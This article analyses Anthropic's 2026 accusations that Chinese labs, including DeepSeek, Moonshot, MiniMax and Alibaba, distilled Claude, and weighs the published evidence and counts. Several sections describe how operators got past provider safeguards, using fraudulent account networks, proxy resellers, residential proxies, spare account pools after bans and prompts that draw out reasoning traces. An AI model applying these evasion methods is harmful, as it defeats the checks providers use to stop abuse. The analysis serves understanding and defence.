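Distillation of Gemini was back in the news in early December. *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) linked Google's new reports on its efforts against distillation to the disruption of tools that track search engine results pages (SERPs).

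The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers had turned to distilling Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI acted against similar attempts on their own models. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand, with query patterns that closely matched distillation. Google was banning accounts and preparing further countermeasures. It had not commented publicly, and the story did not name the Chinese companies.

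If the unnamed sources are right, distillation has moved from Anthropic and OpenAI to Google. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures could then improve while the total amount of distillation stayed the same. But the recent release of Gemini 4 could also explain the timing, because developers who distil the best available models would have wanted it even if Anthropic and OpenAI had done nothing. Both explanations could be true, and a rise in demand at Google isn't enough to tell them apart.

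## Anthropic's February 2026 case against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gave both company names and traffic figures, whereas OpenAI had earlier only named a company and Google had only given a count of prompts. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax was the least known of the three companies. All three had models in the top 15 on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed.

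Anthropic also explained how it found the traffic and why it blamed each lab. It gave more detail than OpenAI or Google did, but it did not publish the logs behind its conclusions.

### Three campaigns of very different sizes

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Just under 1% | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
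| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four fifths | Agentic coding, tool use, orchestration |

In agentic work, the model carries out many steps by itself, such as reading a program's files, changing a line, running the tests and trying again. Orchestration means coordinating several tools or agents on one job.

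DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its requests were the most unusual. Besides the grading, some asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning for answers that were already complete. Claude's reply is a reconstruction and may differ from the steps it took, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. That is a reasonable guess, although a company that moderates a Chinese chat app might want the same thing.

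VentureBeat reported that Anthropic described DeepSeek's operation as the most technically sophisticated of the three, but that comparison does not appear in Anthropic's post. Moonshot also tried to extract Claude's reasoning in a later, more targeted phase of its campaign.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 of the 16 million exchanges each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the campaigns had lasted from weeks to months. The average account would have sent about 23 requests a day over one month, or fewer than four a day over six months. Many programmers send more than that. Some accounts were busier, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" for its 3.4 million exchanges, but most of the 24,000 could have passed for ordinary users. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts.

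### From a harmless prompt to a suspicious pattern

A single copy of Anthropic's data-analyst prompt is no evidence of distillation, and even tens of thousands of near-identical copies are weak evidence. A company that sells a data analysis tool might put a fixed instruction like this one before every customer's question. Its traffic would then be repetitive and focused on a single skill, which are two of the signs that Anthropic calls hallmarks of distillation.

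The number of accounts matters more. An honest software company normally sends its traffic through one or a few accounts in its own name, but the data-analyst prompts came from hundreds. Suppose one ordinary account in a thousand ever sends such a prompt, and Anthropic finds 300 accounts that share payment methods. It would expect fewer than one of the 300 to send the prompt by chance. If all of them do, somebody is almost certainly coordinating them.

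Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It thought this suggested load balancing, which here means spreading requests across many accounts to get more of them through, keep working if one account fails, and avoid attention. Load balancing is ordinary engineering, and a business that keeps hitting Anthropic's usage limits might do it without training a model. Anthropic can use these signals to link accounts to a common operator, but not to tell what the operator does with the answers.

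Anthropic has to look at the contents of requests to judge their purpose. The last hallmark it lists is that the requests correspond closely to whatever is most valuable for training a model. Grading and reasoning requests fit, but they have other uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, lists the common distillation methods in *Adversarial Distillation*. It acknowledges that every one of them can also serve benign purposes, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

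Three days after the disclosure, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka raised a practical version of this problem in the Latent Space podcast episode *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat* (2026). He said that he uses almost the same script to test a model as to distil one, since both involve sending a long list of questions and saving the answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, replied that providers probably look at the volume of requests and at repetitive patterns across similar accounts. Another speaker, Swyx, added that developers may run a benchmark three to five times, but that tens or hundreds of thousands of requests point to distillation.

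Swyx's threshold is too low for agentic benchmarks, where each attempt at a task can take dozens of requests. Five runs of a 500-task benchmark, at 50 requests per task, come to 125,000 exchanges, not far below DeepSeek's total. Benchmarking wouldn't explain the grading and political rewrites that Anthropic described, but a provider that looked only at volume could easily mistake benchmarking for distillation.

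Raschka also expected distillation to cover a broad range of topics, and benchmarks or customer service bots to be narrower. Anthropic treats concentration on a few areas as a warning sign, whereas Google had relied on the breadth of the questions in its own case. Both companies could be right, because a developer may want to copy a single skill or all of them, so an outsider can infer very little from the breadth of the traffic alone.

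### Linking the accounts to a lab

Anthropic said it had attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", partly by correlating IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. A match to an address at a lab's own office is strong evidence that someone there sent the requests. But a proxy service hides its customers' addresses, so a match may show only that several accounts use the same reseller. Anthropic didn't say which kind of match it had found.

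Anthropic says request metadata let it trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. If that is correct, people at DeepSeek were using Claude despite Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China. Few private programming projects need synchronised accounts with shared payment methods, which suggests that the researchers were not using Claude just for their own projects. The tracing does not show whether the company's leaders knew. Lambert thought that a small team was very likely responsible and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation was unaware of it.

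The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of metadata, which Anthropic didn't disclose. A researcher's name on a registration form would be weak evidence because anyone can type it in, but a connection to the researcher's work computer would be much stronger.

Anthropic said the metadata for Moonshot "matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff". This would suggest that people with authority in the company supported the campaign, and it would be difficult to blame on a curious junior employee. However, a reseller that opens accounts under false identities could copy a real engineer's details from a public profile, and common names can produce accidental matches, so one match would mean little. Matches with several senior people from the same lab would be good evidence, since a reseller inventing customers has no obvious reason to choose them, but Anthropic didn't report how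 many it had found.

Anthropic mentions no individuals in its case against MiniMax. It relied on request metadata and "infrastructure indicators", a term that could cover shared servers or software settings, and compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Shared infrastructure can show that one operator runs a group of accounts, but that operator might be a reseller with many clients. The timing helps only a little in identifying the client, because Chinese labs release models so often that a burst of traffic will usually come shortly before one of their launches. Swyx noted that Moonshot and MiniMax had both just released models and that DeepSeek was expected to follow.

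Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but doesn't say whether it had identified MiniMax by then. The attribution would have been more convincing if Anthropic had recorded MiniMax's name and the skills it expected to improve before the release, because the release would then have tested that prediction.

Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't name the model, but Swyx identified it as Claude Opus 4.6 and took the switch as clear evidence that all the traffic came from MiniMax.

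The speed suggests that someone could change the settings for many accounts at once. A quick switch also makes sense for a distiller, who would want answers from the best available teacher. But ordinary programmers also try new models on release day, and a reseller can move all its customers to the latest version with one change. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how much of Anthropic's normal coding traffic moved in the same 24 hours. A shift of nearly 50% would be striking if 10% of normal traffic moved, but hardly evidence at all if 40% did.

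Anthropic said that catching the campaign early let it observe the whole process "from data generation through to model launch". Klein told Fox News that Anthropic intervened after detecting the activity, but did not say how long after. Watching a campaign for a while is a sensible way to learn how it works and who runs it, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime, so some of the 13 million exchanges may date from after Anthropic noticed the campaign.

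Finally, Anthropic said that in some cases unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This could rule out a mistake in Anthropic's records. The evidence would be strongest if the partners had reached their conclusions independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other labs and cloud providers, and if a partner used those indicators to search for suspicious accounts, its findings would partly repeat Anthropic's judgement. A partner could also confirm that the same accounts were active on its service without knowing who was behind them.

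### The reseller's other customers

Anthropic says the labs reached Claude through proxy services that run networks of replaceable accounts, which it calls "hydra clusters". It says one network used more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

There may be many unrelated customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes resellers in China that offer Claude for as little as 10% of the normal price. They keep prices down partly by pooling free credits and splitting subscriptions between users. A Chinese programmer who just wants help with code has good reason to buy from them. ChinaTalk based its report largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the price may not be typical.

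Mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones makes distillation harder to detect. If an account sends 700 requests and only 100 are for distillation, the other 600 are ordinary work, such as fixing a website or translating an email. Mixing also makes attribution harder when two labs buy from the same reseller, because their requests may come from the same accounts.

The totals also become uncertain. Suppose a network passes on 10 million exchanges, and 3 million of them, spread over all its accounts, belong to a lab's distillation campaign. A provider that counts everything on the affected accounts will report 10 million. If it counts only requests that resemble known distillation prompts, it might report 2 million and miss a third of the campaign. Anthropic hasn't explained which method it used. Its figure of "over 13 million" for MiniMax is a minimum only if the count leaves out other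 customers' requests.

Anthropic also didn't say whether the network's 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000 it attributed to the three labs. If they are, a single reseller supplied most of the 24,000, and the labs may have had no part in opening those accounts.

Some requests for Claude may also never have reached Anthropic, because resellers sometimes secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. Researchers at the German lab CISPA found that "Gemini-2.5", bought through a proxy, scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with almost 84% through Google's own service. A lab that ordered a million Claude answers through such a reseller might have received far fewer from Claude. Anthropic's count wouldn't include the substituted answers, but the lab could still have trained on them.

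Lambert pointed out that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether the labs used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic said proxy networks spread their traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms, but it gave no breakdown for the three campaigns. On the podcast, Lambert also asked for the time frame, since a four-week campaign is very different from a six-month one, and Klein's "weeks to months" could describe either.

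### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic said it had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise distillation in API traffic, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, as well as tools to find large groups of accounts that act together. The tools for finding groups are probably more important against a campaign in which the average account sends fewer than 700 requests. Raschka was uneasy that such monitoring means examining what customers generate, even when they have done nothing wrong.

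Anthropic also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks make it harder to replace a banned account, but they add work for real students and small companies. Sharing indicators with cloud providers should help, since some of the traffic comes through their platforms. Anthropic was still developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers.

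Klein admitted that there was no immediate "silver bullet" and said the problem was larger than Anthropic. In February the company wrote in its post that the campaigns were growing in intensity and sophistication, but it did not publish how many accounts it had banned, how many innocent customers it had suspended or how much of the traffic had returned by other routes.

### Could 150,000 exchanges matter?

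Lambert published the most detailed technical criticism the day after the disclosure, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next big model, V4, or on whichever model they were for. He thought the exchanges looked like a small experiment, and suspected that Anthropic had put DeepSeek first because it was the one Chinese AI company Americans had heard of.

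Lambert took the other two labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. By comparison, Olmo 3's training set for supervised fine-tuning contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be very reasonable. The traffic could therefore have meaningfully improved the two labs' models.

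Lambert's assumption about length may be too high. A model working as an agent often sends a short reply, waits for a tool to run and then sends another, and each reply may count as a separate exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the two labs' 16.4 million exchanges would yield about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's set. On the podcast, Lambert gave a looser figure of tens of billions of tokens or 100 billion. Even the low estimate is a useful amount of data, but the range is too wide to conclude firmly how much the labs gained.

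In reply to Lambert's point about DeepSeek, one reader of Interconnects suggested that the company may have been better at avoiding detection, and that 150,000 was all Anthropic could attribute with confidence. Latent Space's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of >16 million "industrial-scale distillation attacks"* raised the same possibility and also suggested that DeepSeek may have done most of its distilling earlier, for V3 and R1, when it was harder to catch than a campaign in progress. Both explanations are plausible, but they concern traffic that Anthropic didn't report.

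A small number of exchanges can also be more valuable than it appears. Anthropic says that distillers sometimes use Claude to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A lab can give its student model the same task repeatedly, so each exchange may support a lot of training. A lab could also train its own grader on Claude's scores and then use it without querying Claude again. According to VentureBeat, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built a reasoning model in early 2025 in 26 minutes for under $50 in computing credits, which can't have required much data. However, DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by 2026, so it had less to gain from a small set of examples than those researchers did.

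Lambert noted that training on a strong teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and that finding out which answers help is a research problem. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges suggest that its early tests had shown some benefit. A lab might try 150,000 exchanges without such evidence, but it probably wouldn't go to the trouble of collecting millions through scattered, rate-limited accounts.

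Klein and Lambert disagree about how far distillation can take a lab. Klein said it lets a rival extract abilities that Anthropic had produced through reinforcement learning. Lambert answered that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. The two views can be reconciled, because a student can get a better starting point by imitating skills the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning, but still need a great deal of computing power to improve from there.

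Klein called the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic went further in its post, saying that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The traffic data doesn't establish that. Just Security nevertheless took the February disclosures as clear evidence that engineering alone didn't explain China's efficiency gains. Anthropic reported 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, whose R1 had caused the original shock a year earlier, but gave no dates for them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, later urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before settling on new restrictions.

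### Motives and missing evidence

Anthropic used the disclosure to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long supported. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic went public then partly to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. In January 2025 Amodei had taken no position on reports of distillation and had accepted DeepSeek's description of how it trained its model. Anthropic may have changed its mind because it found new evidence, but outsiders can't tell without dates for the DeepSeek traffic.

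The argument about chips is partly sound. A lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects, so export controls would limit what it can do with those answers. But Lambert pointed out that buying answers from an American model also helps a lab get around a chip shortage, since it would otherwise need its own chips to generate synthetic data. Although he was critical of Anthropic, he gave some support to its position on chip controls. He thought that fully blocking distillation was almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

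Many people accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't answer when asked how their own use of other people's work differed. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) adds that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released that model openly, so the comparison has little relevance to the use of fake accounts. The charge of hypocrisy is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to whether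 the three labs did what it described.

In *The Distillation Panic* (May 2026), Lambert argued that the term "distillation attacks" lumps a standard training technique together with the real abuses, such as lying about one's identity and breaking through a model's protections. The distinction is useful here because Anthropic has much stronger evidence of the abuses. Anthropic can observe fake accounts and disguised routes directly, but it has to infer what the labs did with the answers.

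Outsiders could not check even the stronger part from what Anthropic published. It released no sample of the traffic, no list of accounts and no error rate for its classifiers. Anthropic had fair reasons to withhold some of this, since logs contain the requests of unrelated customers and a full description of the detectors would help people evade them. An independent auditor could have examined the material privately and reported whether it supported the attributions. Anthropic told Fox News that it had shared its findings with US government bodies and industry partners, who may have been able to test them, but the February disclosure included no assessment from any of them. Klein also said that Anthropic had no evidence that the Chinese government coordinated the campaigns, a limit ignored in some of the political reaction.

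Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit, which could have forced the disclosure of more information, including the labs' own records. According to VentureBeat, it might not want to sue because copyright in a model's outputs is doubtful under American law, and a claim for breach of the terms of service, though more straightforward, would be hard to enforce against companies abroad that had used resellers and false names. The three labs had not replied to journalists' questions when the first stories appeared.

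## Anthropic and Alibaba, two counts of one campaign

In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group behind the Qwen models, is far bigger than the three companies Anthropic had named in February. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's count at over 151 million, for a period that only partly overlaps with the first. It didn't explain how the two counts are related. The campaign may have grown enormously after the letter, or Anthropic may have missed most of it the first time.

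### The letter of 10 June

Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called it "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* widened this to the largest campaign against any US AI company. Anthropic could hardly know that, since OpenAI and Google hold their own logs.

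The passages reporters quoted from the letter are mostly about consequences. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned such attacks would help the Chinese military and turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". Anthropic also warned that they would help Chinese companies match the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, a Claude model it had kept from the general public. The Next Web reports that the operators wanted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning. None of these reports explains how Anthropic traced the accounts to Alibaba.

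The warning about Mythos Preview is a prediction, since Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil that model. It said Alibaba had targeted Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which anyone in a supported country could use. Anthropic argued that copying a model's general reasoning can also improve the student model's dangerous abilities, even when the collected exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. It based this claim on its own research but gave no figures.

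Anthropic also presented the campaign as defiance of the White House, which had promised in an April memo to help American labs against foreign distillation. The campaign began on 22 April, at most three weeks after the memo, and the operators may have begun opening accounts before the memo came out. The memo didn't stop them, but the dates reveal little about whether they meant to defy it.

The measures Anthropic wanted from Washington included penalties for companies that distil its models, clearer antitrust rules so that American labs can share more information, and continued controls on chip exports. It pointed out that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and answers to American regulators, which makes it easier to punish than a startup with no business in the United States. Anthropic also had to consider investors, because it filed confidentially to go public that month. Alibaba did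 not comment at the time.

### The counts side by side

Anthropic's September report labels the Alibaba case GTG-16005 and gives a different set of figures.

| | Letter of 10 June | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | About 0.64 million | About 1.64 million |
| Busiest day | Not reported | Nearly 3 million |
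| Accounts | Almost 25,000 in total | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The September period is probably just a convenient reporting window, because Anthropic used the same three months for Moonshot and, according to the letter, Alibaba's traffic began on 22 April. The 151 million figure therefore leaves out at least nine days of the campaign.

The two periods overlap for 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June. If both counts cover the same kind of traffic from the same operators, those days had at most about 28.8 million exchanges. That leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the daily average in the letter.

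The account figures don't match as closely. By the letter's count, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over the whole campaign. On the busiest day in the September report, each account sent roughly 850, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. That one-day figure is higher than the average account's total in Anthropic's February cases.

The operators may have switched from many quiet accounts to fewer busy ones. But both sets of figures could also fit a single practice, with each account running at full speed and lasting less than a day and a half before Anthropic banned it or the operators dropped it. About 750 accounts working at any one time would then have produced the letter's daily average, and the operators would have used almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how long the average account lasted.

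### Growth, late discoveries or a different rule

The simplest explanation is that the campaign grew. Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, far above the letter's average, but didn't say when the peak occurred. To reach 122 million exchanges in the 56 days after 5 June, the operators would have had to average about 2.2 million a day, almost three quarters of that peak. An automated system could do that, but it would be harder if Anthropic was banning thousands of the operators' accounts during those weeks.

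The choice of models is also weak evidence against growth. Anthropic says Alibaba targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although by June another Chinese lab was already distilling the newer Opus 4.8. If four fifths of Alibaba's traffic came after 5 June, Alibaba might be expected to have targeted Opus 4.8 too, especially since MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. But Alibaba may have had a reason to stay with the older models, such as an extraction method that no longer worked on the new one, or Anthropic may have listed only the main targets.

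Anthropic may instead have found more of the earlier traffic later. It dated the letter five days after the period it described, which left little time to trace accounts that didn't obviously belong to the campaign. By September it had had three more months, and it had strengthened its classifiers when it launched its Fable 5 model, which was on sale by 12 June. When analysts link a new group of accounts to a known operator, they can add everything those accounts have sent to the campaign's count.

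If late discoveries explain the entire difference, the traffic ran at a steady 1.64 million exchanges a day and the letter's count included only about 40% of it. A mixture of late discoveries and real growth is more likely. If the letter's count included half the traffic, the true average would have been about 1.3 million exchanges a day until 5 June and about 1.9 million afterwards. Daily traffic would then have grown by a little under half, instead of more than tripling.

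The third possibility is that Anthropic counted different things. Alibaba's staff also used Claude as an engineering assistant to build internal systems for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture. Anthropic describes this use as separate from the distillation, but doesn't say whether its total includes it. In another of its September cases, Anthropic counted about 770,000 exchanges in one lab's process for cleaning reasoning traces over ten days, and over 3 million for the lab as a whole. The wider count is about four times the narrower one, and a similar change in what was counted could explain the whole difference between the two daily averages for Alibaba.

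The kind of work also affects the number of exchanges, because a single agentic task can produce many of them. Alibaba described a test in which its Qwen3.7-Max model worked on one problem for 35 hours and made more than 1,000 tool calls. If the operators gave Claude longer tasks as the campaign went on, the number of exchanges could have risen sharply while the number of tasks stayed the same.

Most likely, the campaign grew and Anthropic also found more of it, but the published figures can't show how much each contributed. Recounting 1 May to 5 June with the September method would mostly settle this. A result near 23 million, the number the letter's average implies for those days, would suggest real growth, while one near 60 million would suggest late discoveries or a wider count.

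Both answers are unflattering to Anthropic, because either it received more than 120 million further exchanges from the campaign after telling senators about it, or it had missed most of the campaign when it told them. A wider counting rule would be less embarrassing, but it would make the 151 million figure a poorer measure of distillation.

### The second pool of accounts

The operators reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts. Anthropic says these relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections to disguise its origin. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to the second.

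This is better evidence of displacement than OpenAI had offered, because Anthropic reports seeing one operator's traffic move from a banned set of accounts to another set. Anthropic doesn't say when the ban happened or how much the traffic fell, so it's unclear how long the move took.

The speed suggests that the second pool already existed. So does the letter's total of almost 25,000 accounts, about five times as many as the first pool held. If the letter and the September report describe the same operation, some 20,000 accounts must have been outside the first pool, most likely in the second. Some of them were probably sending Alibaba's requests before the ban. In that case, the ban removed perhaps a fifth of the accounts, and the operators redirected the banned accounts' requests to the rest.

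The letter's count stops on 5 June. A ban around that date would explain this, but Anthropic's analysts may just have stopped counting then to write the letter.

A distiller who loses 5,000 accounts can buy more from an existing market. Uren describes suppliers who sell foreign phone numbers for text-message verification, produce fake identity documents and, when those fail, recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Their customers also include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, so Uren expects the market to survive any American restriction short of cutting everyone off from the models.

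Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible answer. A repeated instruction is very easy to search for, and would have let Anthropic recognise the traffic after the move to the second pool. Yet the operators still reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. Anthropic may have discovered the instruction late, or let some of the traffic continue while it investigated, as it seems to have done with MiniMax. The total of 151 million exchanges may also include requests that Anthropic's systems blocked, in which case Alibaba collected fewer answers than that.

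### Other labs in the same accounts

Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the phone maker that develops the MiMo models. Anthropic took this as a sign that different organisations often use the same proxy networks. When labs share accounts in this way, a provider could easily blame the wrong one.

Shared payment cards and network connections may identify only the reseller. To connect an exchange to Alibaba, Anthropic has to find evidence in the request itself, such as the fixed instruction, internal file names or a task that only Alibaba's engineers would be doing. Anthropic has to check every request in a shared account this way, because others in the same account could come from DeepSeek or a student in Chengdu.

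Anthropic can evidently separate some of the traffic, since it knew the other two labs were there. But, as in February, it doesn't say whether its total leaves out other customers' requests.

The other labs' known traffic is too small to change the result much. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in two weeks of July and over 400,000 for Xiaomi in March and April. Even if all had passed through Alibaba's accounts and Anthropic had counted them twice, they would make up only about 8% of the 151 million. DeepSeek's traffic outside those two weeks could raise that share. Traffic from the reseller's ordinary customers is a bigger unknown, because nobody has published an estimate of it.

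Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious activity and act against all its accounts at once, instead of banning them one at a time. That makes sense against an operator that has a second pool of accounts ready, but a wrong attribution could affect thousands of accounts and lead Anthropic to name the wrong organisation in a letter to Congress.

Anthropic published less evidence for its attribution to Alibaba than it had in February for DeepSeek and Moonshot, when it at least said that metadata had led to particular researchers or matched the profiles of senior staff. In September it said it had "high confidence" in its attributions and described the operators as "affiliated with Alibaba", which could mean employees of the Qwen team, a contractor or another part of the company.

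### Which Qwen models could have learned from Claude?

Anthropic says Alibaba saved Claude's reasoning, converted it into data for supervised fine-tuning and used it to distil Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic states this as fact, but the release dates are consistent with only part of the claim.

Alibaba (2026) announced the first Qwen3.5 model on 16 February, and Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the same date. Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) covered the next generation, Qwen3.6, on 2 April. Two more Qwen3.6 models followed that month, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). Alibaba officially released Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI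 workflows* (2026) reported.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Distance from 22 April, the start of the letter's count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, first model | 16 February | 65 days before |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | 20 days before |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 April | 5 days before |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview | 20 April | 2 days before |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May | 28 days after |

None of the exchanges in either count could have helped to train the first four models before their release. Opus 4.7 also came out too late to help train Qwen3.5. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates that model to 16 April, two months after Qwen3.5, and lists an earlier Anthropic model, apparently Opus 4.6, from 5 February. That would have left Alibaba eleven days to collect Opus 4.6's reasoning, clean it, train Qwen3.5 on it and test the result. A small final round of training might fit into that time, but it would be very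 rushed.

Anthropic could still be right about the older models. Alibaba may have distilled Claude before 22 April, or bought transcripts that a reseller had saved. It also described Qwen3.5 as a series, so later models or updates under the same name could have used later data. But Anthropic said in its letter that the campaign began on 22 April, and its February post, published a week after Qwen3.5 came out, didn't accuse Alibaba. If Anthropic has since found earlier traffic, it hasn't said how much.

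The dates fit Qwen3.7-Max much better. At the letter's average rate, the operators would have collected about 18 million exchanges in the four weeks before its release. Preview versions appeared on testing platforms before the release, which shortens the time available, but supervised fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and can take only days.

The campaign's targets, which Anthropic says included long tasks and kernel development, also match the skills Alibaba tested in Qwen3.7-Max. A kernel here is a small program that makes a chip carry out a calculation efficiently. In Alibaba's 35-hour test, the model had to write one for a chip it had never encountered in training, and the company says the result ran ten times faster than the chip maker's own version. This match is suggestive, but Alibaba unveiled its own chip alongside the model, so it had good reason to want an AI that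 writes kernels whether or not it used Claude.

Most of the traffic still came too late to shape the version of Qwen3.7-Max that Alibaba released on 20 May. If it ran evenly from May to July, about 78% of the 151 million exchanges took place after that date, and if the campaign grew, the share was higher. Alibaba may have used those later exchanges for updates or a successor, or stored them and never used them.

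Anthropic published no training records or comparison of Qwen's answers with Claude's, but it may have seen better evidence than it released. Alibaba's staff used Claude to work on their development systems, and an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program normally shows it the code. That code might name both the dataset and the model being trained, so Anthropic could have learned about the Qwen models this way. This would be much stronger evidence than the timing of requests, but Anthropic doesn't say that this is how it knows.

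Outsiders can't easily check this. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed, and Alibaba hasn't released the weights. Researchers can download and study the first Qwen3.5 model and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but both came out before the traffic that Anthropic counted.

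## The other labs in Anthropic's September 2026 report

In its September report, Anthropic accused six Chinese labs besides Alibaba of distilling Claude. Their campaigns were smaller, but several did not look like one buyer sending prompts in bulk. Anthropic said two labs passed their own customers' requests to Claude, another fed it old conversations, and a fourth bought transcripts from data vendors. A provider would struggle to spot some of this from its traffic, so it matters how Anthropic found out.

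### Counts and periods

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts | Alleged use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Answering Kimi customers and collecting training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 864,000 | Not reported | Answering DeepSeek customers and collecting training data |
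| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day run | Cleaning reasoning transcripts, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 | Turning stored customer sessions into training data |
| SenseTime | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Training on bought transcripts, writing the training software |
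| MiniMax | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Collecting exchanges through its own reseller |

Anthropic chose a different period for each lab, so the totals can't reliably show which campaign was the most intense. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day. The 14 days Anthropic used for DeepSeek may have been its busiest, in which case its usual traffic was lower than that average.

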